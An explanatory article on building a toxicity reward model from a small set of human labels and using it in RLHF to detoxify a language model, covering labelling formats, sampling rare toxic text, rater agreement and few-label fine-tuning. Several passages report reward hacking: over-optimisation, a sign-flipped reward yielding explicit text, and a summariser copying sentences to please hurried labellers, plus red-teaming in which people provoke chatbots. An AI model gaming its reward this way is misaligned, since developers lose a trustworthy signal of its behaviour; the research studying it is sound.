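# Training a Reward Model on a Small Set of Human Labels to Make a Language Model Less Toxic

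## Toxic text, reward models and the training loop

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to each token that could come next. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, some of it abusive, so the models can write abuse too. To reduce this, developers can have people label a set of texts as toxic or acceptable, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those labels. The reward model gives any text a single score, which is higher for less toxic text. Developers then generate text with the language model, score it with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights (the numbers in the network that determine the token probabilities) to make high-scoring text more likely. This technique is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also helped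 to produce chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The label set can be small, from a few dozen texts to a few thousand, but most of the evidence about using so few labels is indirect. Researchers who trained language models to be less toxic generally used reward models trained on very large datasets, while those who built classifiers from few labels generally did not go on to train a language model with them.

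### What counts as toxic

Most research on toxic text has relied on Perspective API and its definition of toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the tool in 2017 as a free service that gave a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, and argue that the definition never matched the labels behind it. The definition requires both rudeness and a likely exit, but Jigsaw's instructions told labellers that either was enough. It is also doubtful that toxicity generally makes people leave, since in one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there.

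Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. No successor has the same standing, but a project with its own labellers doesn't need one. Such a project counts text as toxic if its labellers judge it rude, insulting, threatening or hateful under their written policy. Many published tests cover only hate speech, a narrower category of abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group.

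### Why language models write abuse

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. If a certain opening often leads to an insult on the web, a model that predicts well gives the insult a high probability.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) counted a document as toxic if its Perspective score was 0.5 or more. They found that 2.1% of documents were toxic in one large web corpus, and 4.3% in the corpus used to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities, but GPT-2's training data still included at least 40,000 documents shared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 shared on a white nationalist forum that it banned.

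They then cut about 100,000 web sentences in half and gave the first halves (the prompts) to five models, which wrote continuations (the completions). GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic completion in 25 tries 88% of the time after a toxic prompt and 48% of the time after a harmless one. Counting a single toxic completion in 25 is a strict test, and these models lacked the further training that chat products now get, but the result showed that a model could write toxic text without being provoked. Some of the harmless prompts that led every model to write something toxic contained an opening quotation mark or broke off after a phrase such as "full of". A plausible reason is that writers on the web often open a quotation to report something nasty.

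### Why a word list is not enough

When Gehman and colleagues set GPT-2's probability of writing any word on a list of slurs and profanity to zero, the figure fell only from 48% to 43%.

Much abusive text contains no offensive words. *ToxiGen* (2022) introduced 274,186 machine-written toxic and benign statements, 98.2% of which contain no profanity or slurs. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020), a disguised insult ending "A bench can support a family" scored just 0.1 on Perspective, and a classifier trained on ordinary toxicity data caught 1% of veiled offences.

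The opposite error is as common, because people repeat hateful words to reject them. Someone who writes that a slander against Jews goes back to medieval stereotypes has to mention the slander. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of such replies as hateful. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model, flagged 9%. Although Perspective was a trained classifier, it relied on keywords much as a word list does. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote thousands of short test sentences and had five people check each one. Perspective recognised nearly all the openly hateful statements, but it was right about only 16% of sentences that quote hate to denounce it and 4% of those that negate it, such as "nobody in this group deserves to die".

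Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride, are even harder, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and vicious from another. Perspective got 28% of these right in *HateCheck*. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems, built on large language models, against community members' judgements of 300 posts. None matched those judgements reliably, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

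Sarcasm and jokes raise a different problem. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their tests because they found no agreement across their interviews with campaigners and the earlier literature on which jokes are hateful. No classifier can settle such a case on its own, so a person has to decide and record the decision as a label.

### One prompt through the loop

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here toxic and acceptable, usually by computing a score for how strongly the text fits one of them. Developers normally build one by fine-tuning, which means taking a network that has already learned a lot about language and training it further on a narrower set of data, in this case labelled examples. The finished classifier can serve as the reward model.

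Reinforcement learning can change the language model using only a score for each output, whereas ordinary fine-tuning needs examples of good text to imitate. The model generates text, receives a score, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. This suits toxicity, which people find easier to recognise than to specify. The language model being trained is called the policy, and a frozen copy from before training serves as the reference model.

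To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the model could write only four completions of the prompt "My brother's new flatmate is". The figures are invented.

| Completion | Reward model's score | Probability before | Probability after some updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nurse who works nights | 2.0 | 40% | 45% |
| tidier than he is | 1.8 | 30% | 34% |
| late with the rent again | 0.9 | 20% | 18% |
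| a useless idiot | −3.1 | 10% | 3% |

The policy samples several completions, and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline, here the average of about 1.2, and adjusts the weights slightly to make completions above it more likely and those below it less likely. The updated policy then samples new completions, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. The insult has become rare, as intended. The remark about the rent has also become less likely because the reward model scored it below average, although nobody would call it toxic. Training the policy this way passes on every quirk in the reward model's scores, including those on matters the labellers never judged.

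A real model can write almost anything, including text that is inoffensive because it is meaningless. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each completion, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

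KL = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / ρ(y)]

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of writing completion y, and ρ(y) is the reference model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The shift in the table comes to about 0.04 nats. Had the policy collapsed into writing nothing but the line about the nurse, the divergence would be 0.92 nats. During training, each completion earns an adjusted reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β · ln[π(y) / ρ(y)]

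The reward model supplies r(y), and the developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. A high β keeps the policy close to that model, including its tendency to produce insults, while a low β lets the policy change more to raise its score. The penalty helps keep the text coherent and keeps it close to the kind of writing on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

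### From video clips to toxic comments

Learning a reward from human judgements predates its use on language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A network learned to predict the answers, and an agent learned to increase the reward that the network predicted. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which it would be hard to write a reward by hand.

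In the same experiments, when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent sometimes went wrong in odd ways. In the game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. Their reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer, and they updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. With 5,000 human comparisons, the policy learned to continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style. Labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive style.

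The training loop optimizes the reward its code computes, even when that is the opposite of what its designers intended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a run in which a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but because the researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, it soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

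Toxicity research developed alongside this work from 2020, with the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* as a common test, and the two were soon combined. Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, ran the full loop on a small version of GPT-2. Before training, 70% of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic completion in 20 tries, as scored by Perspective; afterwards 4% did. They aimed for a KL divergence of 18 nats, which is a large departure from the reference model. At that divergence, a typical completion is about 65 million times likelier under the policy than under the reference model. The experiment shows that the loop can work, but its reward model had learned from about 1.8 million labelled comments, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred labels would be enough.

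Researchers still use the same setup. *Text Detoxification* (2025) applied it to rewriting toxic sentences, with a reward that combined a toxicity classifier's output and a measure of how well the rewrite kept the meaning. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used detoxification with PPO as a test case for a more general training method, and judged the results with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward.

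### The appeal of a small label set

A small set of labels is attractive partly because it is inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Judging a paragraph takes longer than judging a two-second clip, and trained labellers earn more than the minimum, but the total is still far below the cost of labelling data for a general-purpose tool such as Perspective, whose main toxicity model was trained on hundreds of millions of annotations.

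Control over the policy probably matters more. A support forum for abuse survivors and a site for political argument need different rules, and both will want to change them. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) proposed that small organisations build classifiers from their own examples and revise them within a day. On one set of deliberately tricky offensive messages, a large language model adapted with 80 labelled examples outperformed an older, smaller model trained on 24,000.

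Developers can now do without labels by writing the policy into a large language model's prompt and asking the model to judge text against it. This is even cheaper, and the policy is quicker to revise. However, Chance and Chang's results suggest a limit. When they added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' stated reasons changed more than their decisions. Labelled examples might convey what definitions cannot, though the study did not test them.

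Mozes and colleagues tested their classifiers on a fixed set of messages and never trained a language model against them. Scoring text accurately is harder during training. Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote two million completions in training, or 400 for every human comparison, and each update favoured whatever had scored well, including text that had scored well by mistake. A classifier that is right about 95 in 100 ordinary comments may be wrong about exactly the completions that training makes more common. After some point, the score keeps rising while the text, as careful readers would judge it, stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. That point may be a long way off for a reward model trained on 1.8 million labelled comments, but it is much less clear how far a language model can be optimised against one trained on 80, or even 5,000.

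## Collecting a small set of human judgements

How useful a few hundred labels are depends on the question labellers answer and the texts they read. Most of the evidence on both comes from studies that only built a classifier. The exceptions are two OpenAI projects and one DeepMind project, which used their labels to train a language model, though reducing toxicity was at most one of their goals.

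### What labellers see

A labeller normally sees a text, a question and a short written policy with some worked examples. The wording of the question matters. For *Ex Machina* (2016), which used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which labellers agreed most. Labellers had to say whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, choosing from five answers: an attack on the recipient, an attack on someone else, an attack that the writer was quoting or reporting, some other attack, or none. The researchers then reduced these answers to whether the comment contained any attack. Developers who want their model to be able to discuss abuse should keep the answer about quotation separate, because classifiers often mistake quotation for abuse.

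Labellers also had to pass a ten-question test, and further test questions made up about a tenth of their work. The project removed anyone who scored below 70%, which was only about 2% of labellers.

Labellers judging a language model's output need to see the prompt as well as the completion. For example, "All of them" is harmless if the prompt asks which biscuits someone ate, but toxic if it asks which refugees should drown.

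### Yes or no, a rating, or a choice

If labellers say yes or no to each text, the reward model's raw score r (its logit) converts directly into the probability that people would accept the text:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

A score of zero means the text is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, and a positive score means it is probably acceptable. The human labels determine the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable text.

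Comparisons can't do this. The labeller sees two completions of one prompt and picks the better, and the reward model learns to predict the choice from the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In the earlier example, the remark about the nurse scored 2.0 and the insult scored −3.1, which gives a 99.4% chance that labellers prefer the first. Scores of 12.0 and 6.9 would give the same prediction, because the difference is also 5.1. Two insults could therefore both score well above zero, or two kind remarks well below it, and still be consistent with all the labels.

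The lack of a fixed zero point doesn't affect the basic weight update, because the update compares each completion's score with an average, and any constant added to every score cancels out. But it matters when a developer wants to discard toxic outputs, report how many there are, or decide when to stop training.

People find it easier to say which of two texts is worse than to score either one, and a comparison can separate a mild jibe from a cruel one when both would get the same yes/no label of toxic. Comparisons can also be quick to collect. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, though these carry less information than 36 separate judgements would. A drawback for detoxification is that labellers must choose even when both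 texts are harmless, so the reward model also learns which harmless texts they prefer.

Graded scales have several problems, which Ziegler and colleagues encountered when they began with ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often ranked texts alike but used different parts of the scale. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Ratings also drifted during training, as labellers adjusted to the policy's changing output. A scale can mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable text if the instructions say, for example, that anything below 4 is unacceptable, but the project could then simply ask whether each text is acceptable.

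Some teams combine formats. Raters for DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow chose the best of several responses and also flagged cases where all of them were poor (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Training then pushed the scores of the flagged responses below zero, which gave the comparisons a rough absolute reference point. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers also answered yes/no questions, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class, but these answers were for evaluating the models.

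### Ten toxic texts in 500

If 2% of a model's completions are toxic, 500 random ones contain about 10 toxic cases, though the number could easily be 5 or 15 by chance. Those few have to represent threats, slurs, veiled insults and whatever else the policy covers, and the project must hold some back for testing. Comparing pairs of completions barely helps, because only about 4% of random pairs include a toxic one, so only about 20 of 500 comparisons bear on toxicity.

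Finding 200 toxic cases this way would take 10,000 labels if 2% of the samples were toxic. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or about 8 cents a comment. At that price, 10,000 labels would cost roughly $830. Many organisations could afford that, but the true rate may be well under 2%. Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in only 0.9% of 37,611 random comments, and Sparrow's starting model seldom wrote anything harmful unless a user provoked it.

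Projects therefore look for toxic text where it is common. Wulczyn and colleagues added comments that users wrote around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. But the researchers estimated that moderators warned or blocked the writer after fewer than a fifth of attacks, so the added comments probably over-represent the kinds of attack that moderators notice.

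The obvious equivalent for a language model is to provoke it. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) paid people to coax offensive replies out of chatbots. The resulting dialogues contained 78,874 messages from people and bots, and 39% were offensive. Usefully, much of what people wrote to provoke the bots contained no profanity. But in data like this, toxic replies mostly follow hostile prompts, so a reward model might learn to mark down any reply to a hostile prompt, even a calm one. Labelling plenty of calm replies to the same prompts should reduce that risk.

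An existing classifier can also act as a filter. To find hostility to immigrants, Hakimi and colleagues used one language model to reduce 277,902 comments to the 25,974 about immigration, and another to raise the share of apparently hostile comments in the labelling sample to 40%. Human labellers confirmed only 49% of those as hostile. The false alarms are still useful, because harmless text that looks hostile is worth having in a training set. Misses are worse, because text that the filter overlooks never reaches a labeller, and the new classifier then misses the same kinds of text. The researchers checked 500 comments that the first filter had discarded and found none about immigration, but they used a language model for the check.

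Keyword searches have the same weakness. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of searching for news about contraception. Articles that use the term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives, even though the term seems precise.

A third approach is to ask people to write abuse that a classifier will miss. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments labelled 74% of such messages safe. Its successor, trained with the first batch of messages, labelled 32% of a second batch safe. The method finds cases that the classifier gets wrong, but paid workers invent the messages, and a language model may never write anything like them. The method also collects only abuse that looks harmless, so a project that relied on it would still lack examples of harmless text that looks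 abusive, such as a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it.

All these methods also move the boundary between toxic and non-toxic text that yes/no labels are supposed to set. Suppose that half the training sample is toxic, against 2% of the model's ordinary output. Even if the sample is otherwise representative, a text that the reward model gives a 50% chance of being toxic would be toxic only about 2% of the time in ordinary use. Adding 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 98/2) to every score corrects this if the developer knows the 2% rate. To estimate that rate, it is worth labelling some random completions and keeping them out of training. With 500 of them, the estimate would be 2%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points.

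### When labellers disagree

Researchers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for systematic disagreement. Two raters who each call 10% of texts toxic would disagree on 18% of them if they labelled at random. If they actually disagree on 10%, alpha is 1 − 10/18, or 0.44. This is mediocre even though they agree on 90% of texts, because most of that agreement is about text that is obviously fine.

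Mozes and colleagues report that crowdworkers' agreement on online toxicity typically falls between 0.4 and 0.6, and Wulczyn and colleagues' figure was 0.45. Mozes and colleagues' three expert labellers reached 0.72 on 150 examples, but they judged whether answers to controversial questions were neutral and well explained and covered several perspectives, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The result suggests that a small, well-briefed team can be fairly consistent, but we don't know from it how consistent the team would be about insults.

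The usual remedy is to collect several labels per text and take the majority. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of the time, for three times the money. Five raters would reach 94%.

When toxic text is rare, even a majority vote of three raters can produce many false toxic labels. If 10 of 500 random completions are toxic and raters are right 80% of the time on both toxic and harmless text, a single rater would catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 98 of the 490 harmless texts. A majority of three would catch about 9 and still wrongly flag about 51. Real raters make far fewer mistakes on bland text than this assumes, but a random sample can still end up with more false toxic labels than true ones.

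To measure the gain from extra raters, Wulczyn and colleagues collected 20 labels on each of 8,000 comments. They treated the majority label from ten raters as the truth and tested how well other raters predicted it. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. One rater reached 0.885, three reached 0.955 and ten reached 0.985, so most of the gain came from the second and third raters.

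With a fixed budget, each repeat label means one fewer new text gets labeled. Hakimi and colleagues used their repeat labels on the test set, where an error distorts every later measurement. Three or six people judged each of the 1,200 test comments, while each of the 3,800 training comments got one label. This seems a sensible default for a small project.

A project that collects several votes on each comment should keep them all. A majority label hides the difference between a comment that six out of ten people call an attack and one that all ten do. When Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on the share of raters who saw an attack, rather than on the majority label, the classifiers got better even at predicting the majority label. In their best model, AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.966.

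Voting can't remove errors that raters share. If none of them recognises a coded slur, or all of them consider a dialect rude, extra votes only make the wrong label look more certain.

### A taste for copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues found that the number of labels they needed depended heavily on the task. For style, 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 or 20,000, and results got worse only below 5,000. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, their main models used 60,000. Toxicity seems closer to style, since a reader can usually judge it from the text alone, while judging a summary requires checking it against the original. This is a guess, because they did not train a model on toxicity.

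After training, the summarisation policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 before training. Labellers also preferred the model's news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but the researchers, who had read both, disagreed. OpenAI's explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by picking whichever summary copied. Their choices trained the reward model to favour copying, which in turn trained the policy to copy.

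The agreement figures hint that the labellers shared a shortcut. Labellers chose the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. On Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, a labeller and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. The labellers agreed somewhat more with one another than with the researchers, whose judgement they were supposed to reproduce. High agreement among labellers is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right. A better check is for the person who wrote the policy to label about a hundred of the same texts and compare the results.

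Labellers in a hurry may be tempted to judge toxicity by looking for swear words. Labels made this way will be consistent, but a reward model trained on them will be little better than a list of swear words.

### One rule at a time

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it is better to ask less ambiguous questions than to average over confused answers. Hakimi and colleagues had the same experience. In a first pilot, they asked one overall question about hostility to immigrants, and agreement was just 0.175 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to alpha. They then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Alpha was 0.49 in a second pilot and 0.43 in the main study. They had also screened their labellers by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Separating the questions also showed that people disagreed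 more over hostility than over the topic.

DeepMind took this further with Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". They gave each participant one rule, asked them to talk the model into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. Participants who aimed at one rule broke that rule more often than those who tried to get any harmful response, even though the second group could see the full list of harm rules. The method steers labellers towards the toxic cases that a data set lacks, but nobody probes for a harm that no rule describes. In at least 19 of the dialogues where participants aimed at harm in general, they found problems outside the rules.

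To test whether specific questions gave better labels, the researchers had people rate 1,078 dialogues against individual rules and against one general rule about harm. Agreement was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The researchers also trained two classifiers on the same few hundred dialogues. The first was given each rule and predicted whether the dialogue broke it, with an AUC of 0.85. The second only labelled dialogues safe or unsafe, with an AUC of 0.77. The classifiers also differed in design, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

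Asking about each rule separately means more questions per text and, for some rules, more distress for raters. Glaese and colleagues let raters skip rules that upset them and limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics. The rules on insults, stereotypes and microaggressions were among those with less data and among those on which the finished model did not improve. The researchers suspect the shortage of labels was one cause. A detoxification project has the same problem throughout, because nearly all the text it needs labelled is unpleasant to read.

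### Choosing which texts to label

In active learning, a classifier trained on the first labels helps to choose the next texts for people to label. The most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the texts that the classifier scores closest to even odds. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) describes a two-step version of active learning for comments on LGBTQ+ news. The researchers first labelled 900 comments that their model had most confidently placed in two under-represented categories, which helped to fill those categories. They then labelled another 900 for which the model's predictions were least certain.

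Uncertainty sampling can fail badly when toxic text is rare. Silcock and Löwe built a classifier for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of their comments. They started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments, then added ten batches of 100. With uncertainty sampling, the final classifier recognised 2% of the hate directed at other religious groups, compared with 17% when the batches were chosen at random. A classifier trained mainly on hate against Muslims classified most hate against other religious groups as harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling selected only about 27 such comments out of 1,000.

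The best method in the test, discriminative active learning, trains a second model to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then picks the texts that look least like anything already labelled, regardless of the classifier's confidence. It reached 55%. Even so, with every method, more than 80% of the comments the classifier flagged were false alarms. The failure also depended on the task. In a repeat of the test on news topics, which are easier to tell apart, uncertainty sampling found 90% of the missing group.

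Hakimi and colleagues had already filtered their data for relevant comments, and none of the four selection methods they tested reliably beat random choice with up to 530 labels. A small project that has already enriched its sample in this way may gain little from adding active learning.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports a large benefit from selecting which examples to label in Google's advertising business. A language model classified ads as clickbait or benign, and experts then labelled pairs of very similar ads that the model had classified differently. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts better when trained on 250 to 450 of these labels than when trained on about 100,000 crowd labels. On the easier of two tasks, its agreement (measured by Cohen's kappa, which works much like alpha) rose from 0.36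 to 0.56. A model about half the size barely improved.

However, the comparison changed both which ads people labelled and who labelled them. The experts agreed with one another at about 0.8, while the crowd agreed with the experts at 0.59 on one task and 0.41 on the other. Krause and Chang say the method needs expert agreement above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which none of the toxicity studies here achieved.

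Researchers are also studying which comparisons to request. Some pairs improve a reward model more than others, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a method for selecting them. The number of labels it is guaranteed to need depends on how hard the particular problem is. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the value of a question also depends on who answers it, so a project could choose the labeller along with the pair. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares selection methods by training both reward models and language models on the pairs they choose. However, it tests general abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, and uses a large language model instead of people to judge the pairs.

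Cheap machine labels weaken the case for careful selection. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer the same two questions on all 25,974 filtered comments for $28. For three of the four base models they tried, a classifier trained on these labels beat one trained on 3,800 human labels that had cost $316. But the classifiers trained on machine labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A moderator reviewing only the doubtful cases would miss these confident errors, and a reward model that made them would give large rewards to the wrong text.

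## Training the reward model on few labels

Training a reward model on existing labels takes little code and sometimes less than an hour. It is much less clear how many labels the model needs before its scores are useful. Research on toxicity classifiers suggests that 80 can be enough, while research on reward models for general helpfulness puts the minimum near 2,000. However, most of the toxicity studies did not go on to train a language model with their classifier.

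### From predicting tokens to scoring text

As a language model reads, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which converts the hidden state at the end of the text into a single number:

r = w · h + b

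Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the new layer has 4,097 parameters to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the most common design. The network takes the prompt and the completion together as input, so a completion's score can depend on the prompt.

The new layer starts with arbitrary weights, so its first scores mean nothing. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For yes/no labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

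loss = −ln P(acceptable), if people accepted the text

loss = −ln [1 − P(acceptable)], if people called it toxic

As before, P(acceptable) is 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), where r is the reward model's logit. If the model gives a logit of 0.4 to a text that people accepted, P(acceptable) is 60% and the loss is 0.51. With a logit of 3, the loss would be only 0.05. But if people had called the text toxic, a logit of 3 would give a loss of 3.05, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

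For comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for inferring the strength of competitors from the results of their contests. It gives each text a positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into the formula for comparisons given earlier, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of what people chose:

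loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))], if people preferred A

If the better text scores 1.2 and the other scores −0.3, the gap is 1.5. The reward model then gives the better text an 82% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.20. If people had preferred the other text, the loss would have been 1.70. A reward model that always gave even odds would have an average loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, with either kind of label.

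The type of label mostly determines which loss to use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build large sets of preference data, notes that reward models trained as yes/no classifiers have done better than Bradley–Terry models when the labels are noisy.

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons for only one epoch, or one full pass over the training data, because more passes encourage overfitting, where the model learns accidental features of the training examples. But with 80 labels in batches of 16, one epoch gives only five weight updates. Training on so few labels therefore requires more epochs and another way to prevent overfitting.

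### Why a pretrained model can learn from so little

A language model has to pick up on tone and on who is talking about whom to predict the next token well, because an insult and a compliment lead to different replies. Its hidden state therefore already contains much of the information needed to recognise an insult. The reward model only has to learn from the labels which of the distinctions it already makes matter under the project's policy, rather than what an insult is.

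A large network can still overfit a small data set. With billions of adjustable weights and 80 examples, it can fit every label by memorising the texts or by relying on a coincidence, such as most of the toxic examples being about football. Mozes and colleagues noticed overfitting when they fine-tuned large models on small data sets. The main remedy is to freeze the pretrained weights and train very few new ones.

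In prompt tuning, developers place a few trainable vectors before the text, where the model would normally read tokens. These vectors work like an instruction, but training sets their values directly, so they need not match real words. Mozes and colleagues used ten vectors for most of their tests. For PaLM 62B, a Google language model with 62 billion weights, this meant training 81,920 numbers, about one for every 750,000 weights in the model. They also kept the model's original final layer and had the model answer yes or no to a question about the text. The difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no" serves as the logit, and a developer flips the sign if "yes" means toxic.

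Low-rank adapters (LoRA) add a small correction to the model's weight matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. These contain 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as in the original, and restrict the change to eight directions.

Using in-context examples requires no training. Developers put labelled texts into the model's prompt, followed by the text to classify. The model can't overfit in the usual sense, but its answers depend on which examples are in the prompt, and it has to process them again for every new text.

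In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared these methods with only five labels. They trained PaLM 62B on four categories of Wikipedia abuse, then gave it five random examples of a fifth, such as threats. They held out each of the five categories in turn, and the model's AUC on the held-out category averaged 0.73 before it was given the examples. In-context examples raised this to 0.75, prompt tuning to 0.77 and LoRA to 0.79. Only fine-tuning all the weights brought no improvement, with an AUC of 0.72. The gains were small, and the model had already been trained on many labels for related kinds of abuse.

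### Eighty labels

Mozes and colleagues provide the best evidence that a few dozen labels can produce a good toxicity classifier. They used prompt tuning to train two Google models, PaLM 62B and the 11-billion-weight T5 XXL, on between 10 and 2,000 labels. They compared both with published results for BERT, an older and far smaller model whose weights had all been fine-tuned on 24,000 examples.

Their main measure for offensive dialogue was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags):

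F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 on five test sets, averaged over three random draws of the training examples.

| Test set | PaLM, 6 or 12 examples in the prompt | PaLM, 80 labels | PaLM, 2,000 labels | T5, 80 labels | T5, 2,000 labels | BERT, 24,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, plainly offensive | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
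| Single messages, written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Conversations between people | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Conversations with a chatbot, last two turns | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.20 | – |
| Conversations with a chatbot, last four turns | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |

With 80 labels, PaLM clearly beat BERT on the messages written to fool a classifier and roughly matched it on the plain ones. PaLM did worse when a message had to be read in context, scoring between 0.60 and 0.71 on the three sets of conversations. A reward model for detoxification also has to score completions in the context of their prompts. The chatbot conversations, in which people tried to provoke a bot into saying something offensive, are the closest of the five sets to that task. PaLM scored lowest on them, even with 2,000 labels.

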